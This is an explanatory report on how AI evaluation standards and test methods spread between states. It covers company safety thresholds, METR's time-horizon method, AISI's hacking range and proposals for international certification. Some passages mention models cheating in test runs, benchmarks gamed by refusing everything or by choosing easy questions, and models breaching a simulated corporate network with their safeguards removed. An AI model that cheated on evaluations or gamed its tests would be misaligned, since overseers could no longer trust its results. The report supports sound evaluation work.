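| Are the answers acceptable? | 1,000, drawn from the bank | At least 90% acceptable |
| Does the model refuse when it should? | 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Does it answer when it should? | 500 | No more than 5% refused |

A model with 890 acceptable answers out of 1,000 would fail. Without the last test, a model could pass the second one by refusing everything.

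The standard is formally voluntary, but regulators draw on its requirements when they review a service before its public launch. The standard's tests need far less computing power and expertise than finding out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. They are also easier to game, since the provider writes the questions and could choose easy ones.

The 31 risks mostly concern the content of answers, such as challenges to the political system, discrimination and breaches of privacy or copyright. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is guidance and includes no comparable tests.

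China's rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so a developer can release a model abroad without meeting these pass rates. A foreign government that uses Chinese models could borrow the method cheaply, but it would have to write new questions because the Chinese list of unacceptable answers follows Chinese law.

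## AI evaluation methods set by companies and leading evaluators

Many of the methods commonly used to test advanced AI have spread without a vote in any standards body. A company publishes the thresholds it will use to judge its own models, or an evaluator releases software or a scoring method, and others adopt them. These de facto standards change much faster than ISO documents or European harmonised standards, but a few organizations, mostly in the United States and Britain, control the main ones.

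### Company safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first company safety framework in 2023, setting out how it would test its models for dangerous abilities and what it would do if it found them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Most were American, and the others were from Canada, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each company agreed to set thresholds but could choose its own.

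A threshold describes an ability that calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. The definition has no test or pass mark, so OpenAI's staff must judge what counts as "many" systems, and another company could interpret the same results differently.

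Anthropic has a more numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to the summary in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the version in force since July 2026 is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

Companies and evaluators can disagree about whether even a numerical threshold has been met. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up had not reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same report, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR, a California nonprofit that tests leading models, read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks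 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra reports. On 10 November, it amended the filing to state that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

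A company can rewrite its framework at any time, although those that signed the EU's Code of Practice have to satisfy the AI Office. Other governments can read the published text, but they don't help set the thresholds or decide whether a model has crossed them.

### Inspect and MLCommons' benchmark

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote Inspect, a program for running AI tests, and released it in May 2024. An evaluator supplies the tasks, the tools the model may use and a scoring rule. Inspect then sends the tasks to the model, records what the model does and calculates the scores. Users include METR, which moved its tests to Inspect in January 2026. The Vector Institute in Canada helped build a public library of ready-made tests for Inspect.

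A laboratory that downloads one of these tests also gets its prompts and its method of extracting answers. Differences in these details caused much of the disagreement among the British, American and Singaporean scores in the 2024 joint exercise. However, an error in a popular shared test affects everyone who runs it.

Inspect's licence lets anyone use, copy and alter it free of charge. Anyone can propose a change to the main version, and AISI decides whether to accept it. If AISI refuses, a government can keep its own altered copy, but it then has to maintain it. A laboratory in Nairobi could therefore start using Inspect today, but it would still have to pay for computing power and find people who can write good tests.

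MLCommons, the industry group that follows ISO's work on AI as an observer, is closer to a consensus body. Its members include companies and universities from several countries, and its working groups write and revise its benchmarks. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, which tests whether chatbots give unacceptable answers to roughly 24,000 prompts about 12 kinds of hazard. MLCommons keeps half the prompts secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. It has also worked with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation on versions in other languages.

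AILuminate has five grades. To get the top one, a model must give unacceptable answers to fewer than 0.1% of prompts, or fewer than 12 in a set of 12,000. The other grades compare a model with a reference system built from two smaller models. If the reference system fails on 3% of prompts, a model that fails on 1% gets "very good" because it fails less than half as often, and a model that fails on 4% gets "good". Whoever chooses the reference models therefore influences every grade below the top one. If they chose a pair that failed more often, the whole industry would look safer.

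### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon to express what models can do in terms of human work. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

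METR pays software engineers and other specialists to attempt each task so it can measure how long the task takes. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one engineer needs 2 hours and another needs 8, the task length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. If nobody has completed the task, METR usually relies on an expert's estimate.

The model then attempts each task several times, normally six according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff check for runs in which the model cheated or ran out of its allowance of text. METR then fits this curve to the results:

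p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half for any value of β.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of three task lengths. The table compares its results with the curves for two possible horizons, both with β = 1.

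| Task length | Successes in 10 attempts | Predicted, horizon of 4 hours | Predicted, horizon of 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8 | 80% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 5 | 50% | 67% |
| 16 hours | 2 | 20% | 33% |

METR looks for the values of h and β that make the observed results most probable. Here h is 4 hours and β is 1, which match the results exactly. But the results are only about four times as probable with a horizon of 4 hours as with one of 8 hours, so an estimate from thirty attempts is still very uncertain.

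On the same curve, the task length at which the model should succeed 80% of the time is h × (1/4)^(1/β). In the example, this is 1 hour. If success fell more slowly with task length, with a β of 0.5, it would be 15 minutes, although the 50% horizon would still be 4 hours. A government that wants to know what a model can do reliably therefore needs more than the 50% horizon.

METR has had about 230 tasks, grouped into about 80 families of similar tasks. It weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This keeps one large family from dominating the result.

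### How far to trust the estimates

The margin of error is often a factor of two in either direction, so a published horizon of 12 hours could mean anywhere from 6 to 24. In March, METR (2026) examined how much its choices affected the estimates, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the main example. The model's horizon was about 12 hours with all the tasks, but just over 7 when METR left out the 15% or so that are public. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR suspected that the drop mainly showed how much a few tasks can change the result.

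When METR changed the model's few failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though it now had more successes. Those failures had made the original curve flatter, and a flatter curve predicts more success on very long tasks. METR had also just corrected a calculation error that had inflated some recent horizons, which lowered them by up to 20%.

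Outside researchers can redo the analysis because METR publishes its code and results. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changes by less than 10% under every variation tried. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) showed that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

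Outsiders cannot test a new model on METR's time-horizon scale because most of the tasks are private. METR alone decides which tasks to include and which models to measure. Even so, the time horizon is widely used. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople sharing METR's chart, and foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. About thirty governments back that report, so the measure reaches many officials whose countries had no part in designing it.

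### A doubling time of 3.6 months

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's update of 20 November, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers a program can check. METR had warned in May that its older tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

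At this pace, the horizon grows about tenfold a year. In January, METR (2026) had put the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days, or about 3.6-fold growth a year. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about 1,000-fold in the three years an ISO standard usually takes.

The update also covered work that is harder to score. Models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. A government without experienced evaluators therefore cannot yet get a good test by asking a model to write one.

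Governments also cannot assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can do any 27-hour job. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the trend with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, horizon estimates based on METR's method were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived those estimates from another index of model ability, which may account for some of the gap. But a large gap is not surprising, because METR itself had found that models do worse on messier tasks.

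### A test that costs $168 to run

AISI's hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, shows which parts of an evaluation are expensive. It simulates the computer network of a company doing sensitive research. The model starts with a connection to the network but no account on its Windows systems, and has to gain administrative control of the research section. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that AISI wanted to know whether a model could find a way in that nobody had planted.

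Two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the median time and cost.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | – | – |

Almost any government could pay for these runs. Building the test was much harder. It took five months, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had help from the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. If ten specialists had worked on it full-time at $10,000 a month each, their pay would have come to $500,000, about 250 times the cost of twelve runs at the median price.

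Even with this help, AISI misconfigured the router, which let the models reach protected parts of the network sooner than intended. The range also had no human defenders, and AISI had to turn off one Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. The results therefore don't show that the models could break into any company. A less experienced team might have missed such problems or misunderstood their effect.

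AISI also needed OpenAI's cooperation, because in November it tested an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards against hacking switched off. A government testing the public version might mostly record refusals, which would help it judge the safeguards but not what the model could do for someone who got around them.

For models that companies keep on their own computers, access is probably scarcer than the ability to build tests. Although expertise is rare, a government can hire or train people, or use a test that another country shares. But it cannot switch off OpenAI's safeguards without OpenAI's consent. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so the main constraint for those models is having good tests and the people to run them.

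Sharing tests is also difficult. If AISI published Zero Energy in full, developers could train on it, deliberately or by accident. The best models have already solved it, so it now distinguishes them only by speed and cost. A state that received a copy could use it to test weaker models but would soon need a harder test for the strongest. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the institute expects to test other companies' models in the future, which again depends on access.

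### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR has better access than most governments, but the terms vary by project. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' written reasoning. According to reposted comments by METR, the companies decided which non-public evidence it could disclose but did not control the rest of the text. METR (2026) describes tighter terms for a pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.1.

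| Work in 2026 | What METR could use | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| February–March: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Their most capable internal models and non-public evidence | Could withhold non-public evidence; no editorial control |
| Published 1 September: Claude Mythos 5.1 | Ten business days of access, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview | Could review and edit the text, which METR then approved |
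| August–October: research at Anthropic | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact any non-public information |

In its autumn project, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly half a year's work for one person. Many governments could afford that, but few could get Anthropic to open its records as it did for METR, which saw measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used, the scores of unreleased models and the company's forecasts.

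METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of what might slow progress.

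METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table describing what was missing. This is much better than undisclosed redaction, but a ministry in Jakarta still has to take the conclusion largely on trust. Under the OECD's chemical system, by contrast, a regulator relies on foreign inspectors but makes its own judgement from the study's data.

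Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit, because if publishing the evidence sped up its competitors, it could add to the risk that METR was trying to measure. Showing the full evidence confidentially to a few public bodies would reduce this problem, although states without access would still depend on others' judgement.

### Whether other states should rely on these methods

Speed is the best argument for leaving the methods to companies and leading evaluators. In 2026, METR revised its tasks, corrected its calculations and then added harder tasks in less time than a formal committee might need to approve a draft. The people making the changes also run the tests, so they find problems early. States that adopt the methods later can start with working software and avoid some of the early mistakes.

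But a method that changes this quickly is awkward to put into law. If a country required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 10 hours, a model measured at 12 hours would have to comply, but a 20% correction like the one in March would reduce its horizon to 9.6 hours and exempt it. The legislature would have to name a fixed version of the method or accept that METR could in effect change the law. A fixed version would be more predictable but would soon be out of date.

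As critics also point out, companies have a financial interest in the thresholds they set and the results they report, though they don't always choose the most convenient answer. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra its own highest rating for hacking ability, and AISI found that its results supported the rating. In the Anthropic case, however, the public would have known less about how close the company was to its threshold if METR had not seen the private report.

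An outside evaluator has reason to be careful, because a company can refuse to work with it again. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn project but received free use of its models. There is some evidence that these incentives do not stop METR from criticizing Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and Anthropic still gave METR extensive access from August. This is encouraging, but it was one company's choice and does not entitle other evaluators to the same treatment.

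Other states also have little say in what the leading evaluators measure. The professionals whose completion times set METR's task lengths have about five years' experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Their times are a reasonable measure for difficult programming, but a government can learn little from them about whether a model can run a convincing fraud in Kiswahili. Kenya wrote such tasks for the network's third exercise. Other governments could write their own in Inspect, but they would still have no vote on METR's tasks or OpenAI's thresholds.

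A formal vote would not necessarily give small states much more influence. They have votes in ISO but often lack the experts to use those votes well. They may benefit indirectly when better-placed governments learn from leading evaluators. For example, METR works with AISI and gives technical assistance to the EU's AI Office, so its methods can influence public testing in countries where METR has no formal role.

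The AI Office can also demand access to a model for evaluation, so access need not always depend on a company's goodwill. But few AI companies want to leave the EU market. If a country with five million people made the same demand, a company might find it cheaper to withdraw its model from that country than to comply.

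## Proposals for spreading AI evaluation standards between states

Researchers and governments have proposed several ways to spread AI evaluation standards to states that cannot run the tests themselves, though few proposals specify every step.

| Mechanism | Who sets the standard and who tests | What the state does | What it gains | If it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of states | An international body sets it; companies or outside evaluators test | Regulates AI companies and data centres | Trade with certified states | It loses that trade |
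| Recognized test reports | A few qualified institutes do both | Accepts their reports | Results it could not produce | It may miss or misread a warning |
| Pooled testing | Members agree on it; a shared centre tests | Pays a share and acts on the findings | Specialist staff | Its members' companies go unpunished |
| Assistance tied to adoption | A donor or international body sets it; the state's new staff test | Adopts rules and shows that they work | Money and training | The help stops |
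| Conditional access | Exporting states set it; testers vary | Meets the exporters' conditions | Chips, cloud computing or models | Exporters refuse to supply it |

### Certifying states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies or models. The proposal borrowed from ICAO's aviation audits and from the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses how well countries fight money laundering and publicly lists those with weak controls.

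The organization would write minimum standards with companies and national regulators. A state would then have to license large data centres, companies that train advanced models, and the models themselves. Trager and colleagues suggested that licensing might begin at, for example, 10²⁴ computing operations for a model and 1,000 specialist chips for a data centre. A company would describe a planned model to its national regulator, and the company or an outside evaluator would assess its risks. The organization would check whether the state had adopted the rules and could enforce them. It would probably also look at results, which matters because ICAO found that states improved their rules faster than their enforcement.

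Certified states would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified states, and might also refuse to sell those states chips. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short version of the plan, mentions lax rules and failure to enforce them as reasons for refusing a certificate.

In a stricter version, a state could be certified only if its own law contained these trade restrictions. Cutting off trade is expensive, so governments usually prefer to leave punishment to others. Under this version, a government would have to change its law to stop punishing. But if a few large markets left the scheme, the rest might drop the requirement too.

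Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study which found that international treaties were most likely to achieve their aims when they had enforcement provisions linked to trade or finance. This supports the plan, although governments may attach such provisions mainly to agreements they already take seriously.

### A small state with no AI developer

Suppose a state has no company that trains large models. It has one data centre with 1,500 chips, and several firms that build hospital software on foreign models. The firms sell this software only to certified states, at a profit of €2 million a year.

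To keep those customers, the state would have to pass a licensing law, though nobody might ever apply for a model licence. Because the data centre is above the suggested limit, its operator would have to account for its chips, protect its systems from hackers, turn away unlicensed AI companies and report customers who train advanced models. The state would also need someone to check that the operator complied. If a national agency did this for €3 million a year, the state would be €1 million a year worse off than if it stayed out. If the international organization did it for €500,000, the state would be €1.5 million better off. The state would still need officials who could fine the operator, because the organization would have no power to punish.

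Restrictions on uncertified models may cost more than the monitoring fee. If the cheapest model for the hospital software came from China and China was uncertified, the firms would have to switch to another. Under the stricter version, the state would also have to ban imports based on the Chinese model. Customs officers could hardly tell which model a program contained, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

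Under certification, the state would know only that each developer's government had a certified regulator. It would not receive test results for the foreign models its hospitals use. It might also have little influence over the standards. Trager and colleagues suggest giving the most advanced AI states a greater say, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology, while still allowing other states some influence.

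### Proposals since 2023

Trager and colleagues hoped governments would settle the organization's structure within six months of a global summit. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in November 2023. Six months later, governments issued the Seoul Statement, which led to the testing network but not to a certifying body.

Later proposals paid more attention to the models themselves. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* came out of a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists in 2024. The scientists wanted an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together, with market access as a possible incentive. They also proposed early-warning thresholds below which models would need only limited testing. Developers of models above a threshold would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists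 that the system is safe.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and adds its own, a treaty under which safety institutes would oversee audits of models above a computing threshold and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This goes much further than certifying regulators, because an international network could stop a company's work directly.

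### Relying on a few institutes' reports

The 2025 treaty would in effect make a few institutes the examiners for everyone. A more modest arrangement would leave decisions to each government but have it accept the institutes' test reports. The British and American institutes set a small precedent when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. In November 2026 Britain offered its institute's expertise to other countries, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Britain did not announce any agreement for those countries to recognize the institute's results.

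A state that accepted such reports would resemble a consuming member of the Common Criteria arrangement, but AI systems change more after testing than bank-card chips do. Suppose the British institute tests a model in March, using English prompts. In June, a company in the accepting state connects the model to customers' email and bank accounts and offers it in Kiswahili. The March results would reveal little about the new product. A recognition agreement would therefore have to specify the version, tools and languages that each report covers, and the accepting state would need at least one or two people who understand those limits.

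The IDAIS thresholds could reduce this dependence. A national team with modest capabilities might run the limited tests on weaker models and leave the stronger ones to the leading institutes. But someone must first decide which models are weak, and an inexperienced team could misclassify a model by failing to bring out its abilities.

### Sharing a testing centre

Monitoring by the proposed International AI Organization is a form of pooled testing. Trager and colleagues expected it to save states the expense of setting up an agency, updating it as standards changed and protecting it from hackers. Suppose ten states each need a team of 12 specialists, at €250,000 per person per year. Hiring separately, they would pay €30 million a year for 120 people, and might not find that many. A shared centre with 30 specialists would cost €7.5 million a year, or €750,000 per state, and each state could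 consult more than twice as many experts as it would have on its own team.

A shared centre might also improve access. Ten countries of five million people each make up a market of 50 million, which an AI company would be less willing to leave. This would work only if all ten were prepared to restrict a company that refused to cooperate. The most likely hosts are existing regional organizations. In 2025, for example, the Southeast Asian association ASEAN agreed to set up an AI safety network.

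But the 2023 plan would not have given small states access to the leading models. Trager and colleagues expected the home governments of the most advanced developers to supervise them, in order to protect trade secrets. The international service would have monitored firms and data centres in states that asked for it.

### Help in return for adoption

Trager and colleagues also wanted the organization to lend experts to governments and find partners to train their staff. Their model is the help that followed ICAO's 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan. Experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States gave training there, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. The country resolved a significant safety concern. The audit had identified a specific problem, so the helpers knew what to teach and could tell whether the training had worked.

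China has promised more training but has not tied it to any test method. According to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), President Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 places on AI courses for developing countries over five years. If the places were spread evenly over 100 countries, each would get ten a year. A ministry could build a small evaluation team from the graduates if the courses covered testing and the graduates stayed in government.

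A donor that wants a state to run tests as well as pass laws could pay in stages. It might fund five evaluators' salaries for two years once the law is in place, then for three more years if outside experts watch them test a model and find the work sound. Provisional adherents to the OECD's chemical system have a similar incentive, but their laboratories can also hope to sell studies abroad. No comparable market exists yet for AI test reports, so the evaluators might lose their jobs when the donor's money runs out.

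### Conditions on chips, cloud computing and models

Under the 2023 plan, certified states could also make certification a condition for exporting chips and AI models. Trager and colleagues suggested that exporters coordinate so that a buyer refused by one could not go to another, and that governments explore a registry that gives each AI chip an identification number. The rules for data centres would extend the condition to cloud computing by barring operators from renting chips to unlicensed AI companies.

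The United States briefly tried conditional access on its own. A rule issued in January 2025 would have limited exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, with exceptions for 18 close partners and for data centres that met American security requirements. The conditions mainly concerned theft and diversion, not whether the buyer's government could test AI models. The next administration withdrew the rule that May, just before most of it took effect. A small state that had hired staff to meet the conditions would have wasted much of the money. An agreement among several exporters would therefore give it a better reason to invest.

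The threat of withholding chips also affects states unevenly. A state planning a large data centre needs chips and would take the threat seriously, but one that uses foreign models over the internet would barely notice. Cutting off the models would hurt the second state more, but it would also take useful software away from its hospitals and schools, which might then switch to open-weight models from a country that sets no conditions.

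### Which official initiatives include evaluation duties

Governments are pursuing three separate initiatives, but none yet requires states to evaluate AI models. An older European treaty does mention testing.

| Initiative | Position in late 2026 | Evaluation duty |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester Compact | British proposal for 2027 | Independent checks on developers proposed, without details |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Ratified by China; needs three ratifications to start | None among its listed functions |
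| UN scientific panel | Reviews existing research | None |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | First met in July 2026 | None |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | No ratifications as of August 2026 | Testing before first use, "where appropriate" |

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree on the Manchester Compact during Britain's presidency. The announcement from the Prime Minister's Office lists four aims: people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public good. The third aim could become an evaluation requirement, but the announcement does not specify who the experts would be, what access they would have, or what a government must do if a check finds problems. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards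 before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

The G20 includes China, India and Brazil, which are not in the testing network, and the African Union, which represents many states that could not run the tests. But Britain relies on companies' cooperation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. Britain will therefore be asking other states to support checks that no British AI law requires. The government could reply that a British law alone would have little effect on companies in California or Hangzhou.

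China's organization is further along. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first to ratify, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), which gives the number of founding members as 38.

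Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. The organization's functions include building members' capacity, matching countries that need AI with those that supply it, and aligning rules and technical standards, so members could later adopt a shared test method. If they cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide, provided two-thirds of the members attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend and as few as 18 could adopt a standard.

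The UN's bodies have a wider membership but less power. The scientific panel's 40 experts summarize research without prescribing policy, and governments discuss AI at the Global Dialogue. Magliveras thinks neither can lead to binding regulation. The panel could still help a small state by explaining which evaluation methods have good evidence behind them, since reading that explanation takes far less expertise than assessing the evidence.

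### Secrecy, export controls and sovereignty

International inspectors who examine a leading laboratory could learn how it trains its models, and hackers could steal the inspectors' records. Scholars believe that some states used the IAEA to obtain nuclear secrets. Trager and colleagues would reduce the risk by leaving oversight of the leading developers to their own governments. They also point to how the IAEA protects intelligence from its members, through limited access, signed confidentiality agreements and private briefings for the director general. Dangerous test results could be handled similarly. An institute could share its conclusion that a model helps with biological weapons but keep the transcripts to itself.

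Secrecy can also make a standard hard to justify. Suppose a laboratory learns to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computation. The licensing threshold should then fall from 10²⁴ operations to 10²³, but explaining the change might reveal to rivals that such a method exists. The laboratory's government could recommend the lower figure without saying why. Allies might accept that, but a rival would probably suspect an attempt to burden its companies.

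Trager and colleagues expected export controls to make certification necessary for buying advanced chips but not sufficient, because exporters would still weigh other interests. A small state could meet every standard and still be refused chips for unrelated political reasons, which weakens its incentive to comply. Exporters could restore some of that incentive by promising to supply any certified state unless they publish a specific objection.

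Critics may also see certification as foreign control over a country's economy. The 2023 plan partly addresses this by letting each state choose how to meet the standards, enforce its own penalties and decide whether to use international monitors. But if the main markets all require certification, a small state has little choice, as Gruber's work on go-it-alone power would predict. Trager and colleagues admit that making foreign monitoring of companies a condition of trade would be controversial and might undermine the organization.

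Governments would also deny certifiers access to military work. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence and national security because the rules are often unpublished, so a researcher cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist. Certifiers would have the same problem. The 2023 plan and China's organization both cover only civilian AI, so a government could avoid scrutiny by moving a risky project into a military programme.

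### Rivalry and unfinished science

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. If the two set up rival systems instead, each might certify its own partners and exclude products built on the other's models. Hospital software firms would have to maintain two versions or give up some customers. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, a collection of comments from a Central European think tank, treats China's organization as a competitor for diplomatic influence and warns about Serbia's decision to join. It also describes China's bid for leadership as more aspirational than effective so far.

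Rival states can share a test method without recognizing each other's certificates. Trager and colleagues thought a few minimum standards could apply everywhere while allies kept stricter ones among themselves. Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on the principle of early-warning thresholds. Kenya, which belongs to the testing network and also signed the Chinese agreement, could pass methods between the two groups, though it has little power to make either adopt them. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may be politically possible only after a crisis. If so, test methods that both sides already know would be valuable, because governments would have little time to write new ones.

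The science of AI evaluation may not be ready for these proposals. Britain's AI Security Institute warned in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). IDAIS considers testing too coarse to guarantee that an advanced system is safe. Spreading a weak test could do harm because officials might treat a pass as proof of safety, especially in countries without the experts to notice the test's faults.

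Waiting also has a drawback, since those countries would keep using the models without any test results. Trager and colleagues proposed agreeing on the institution first and developing its standards separately. The same approach could work for test methods. States could agree now on how to report a test, who may see the results and how to withdraw a faulty method, and give each test an expiry date. A ministry that adopted a hacking test in 2027 would have to renew or replace it after a year or two, instead of still relying on it in 2032.
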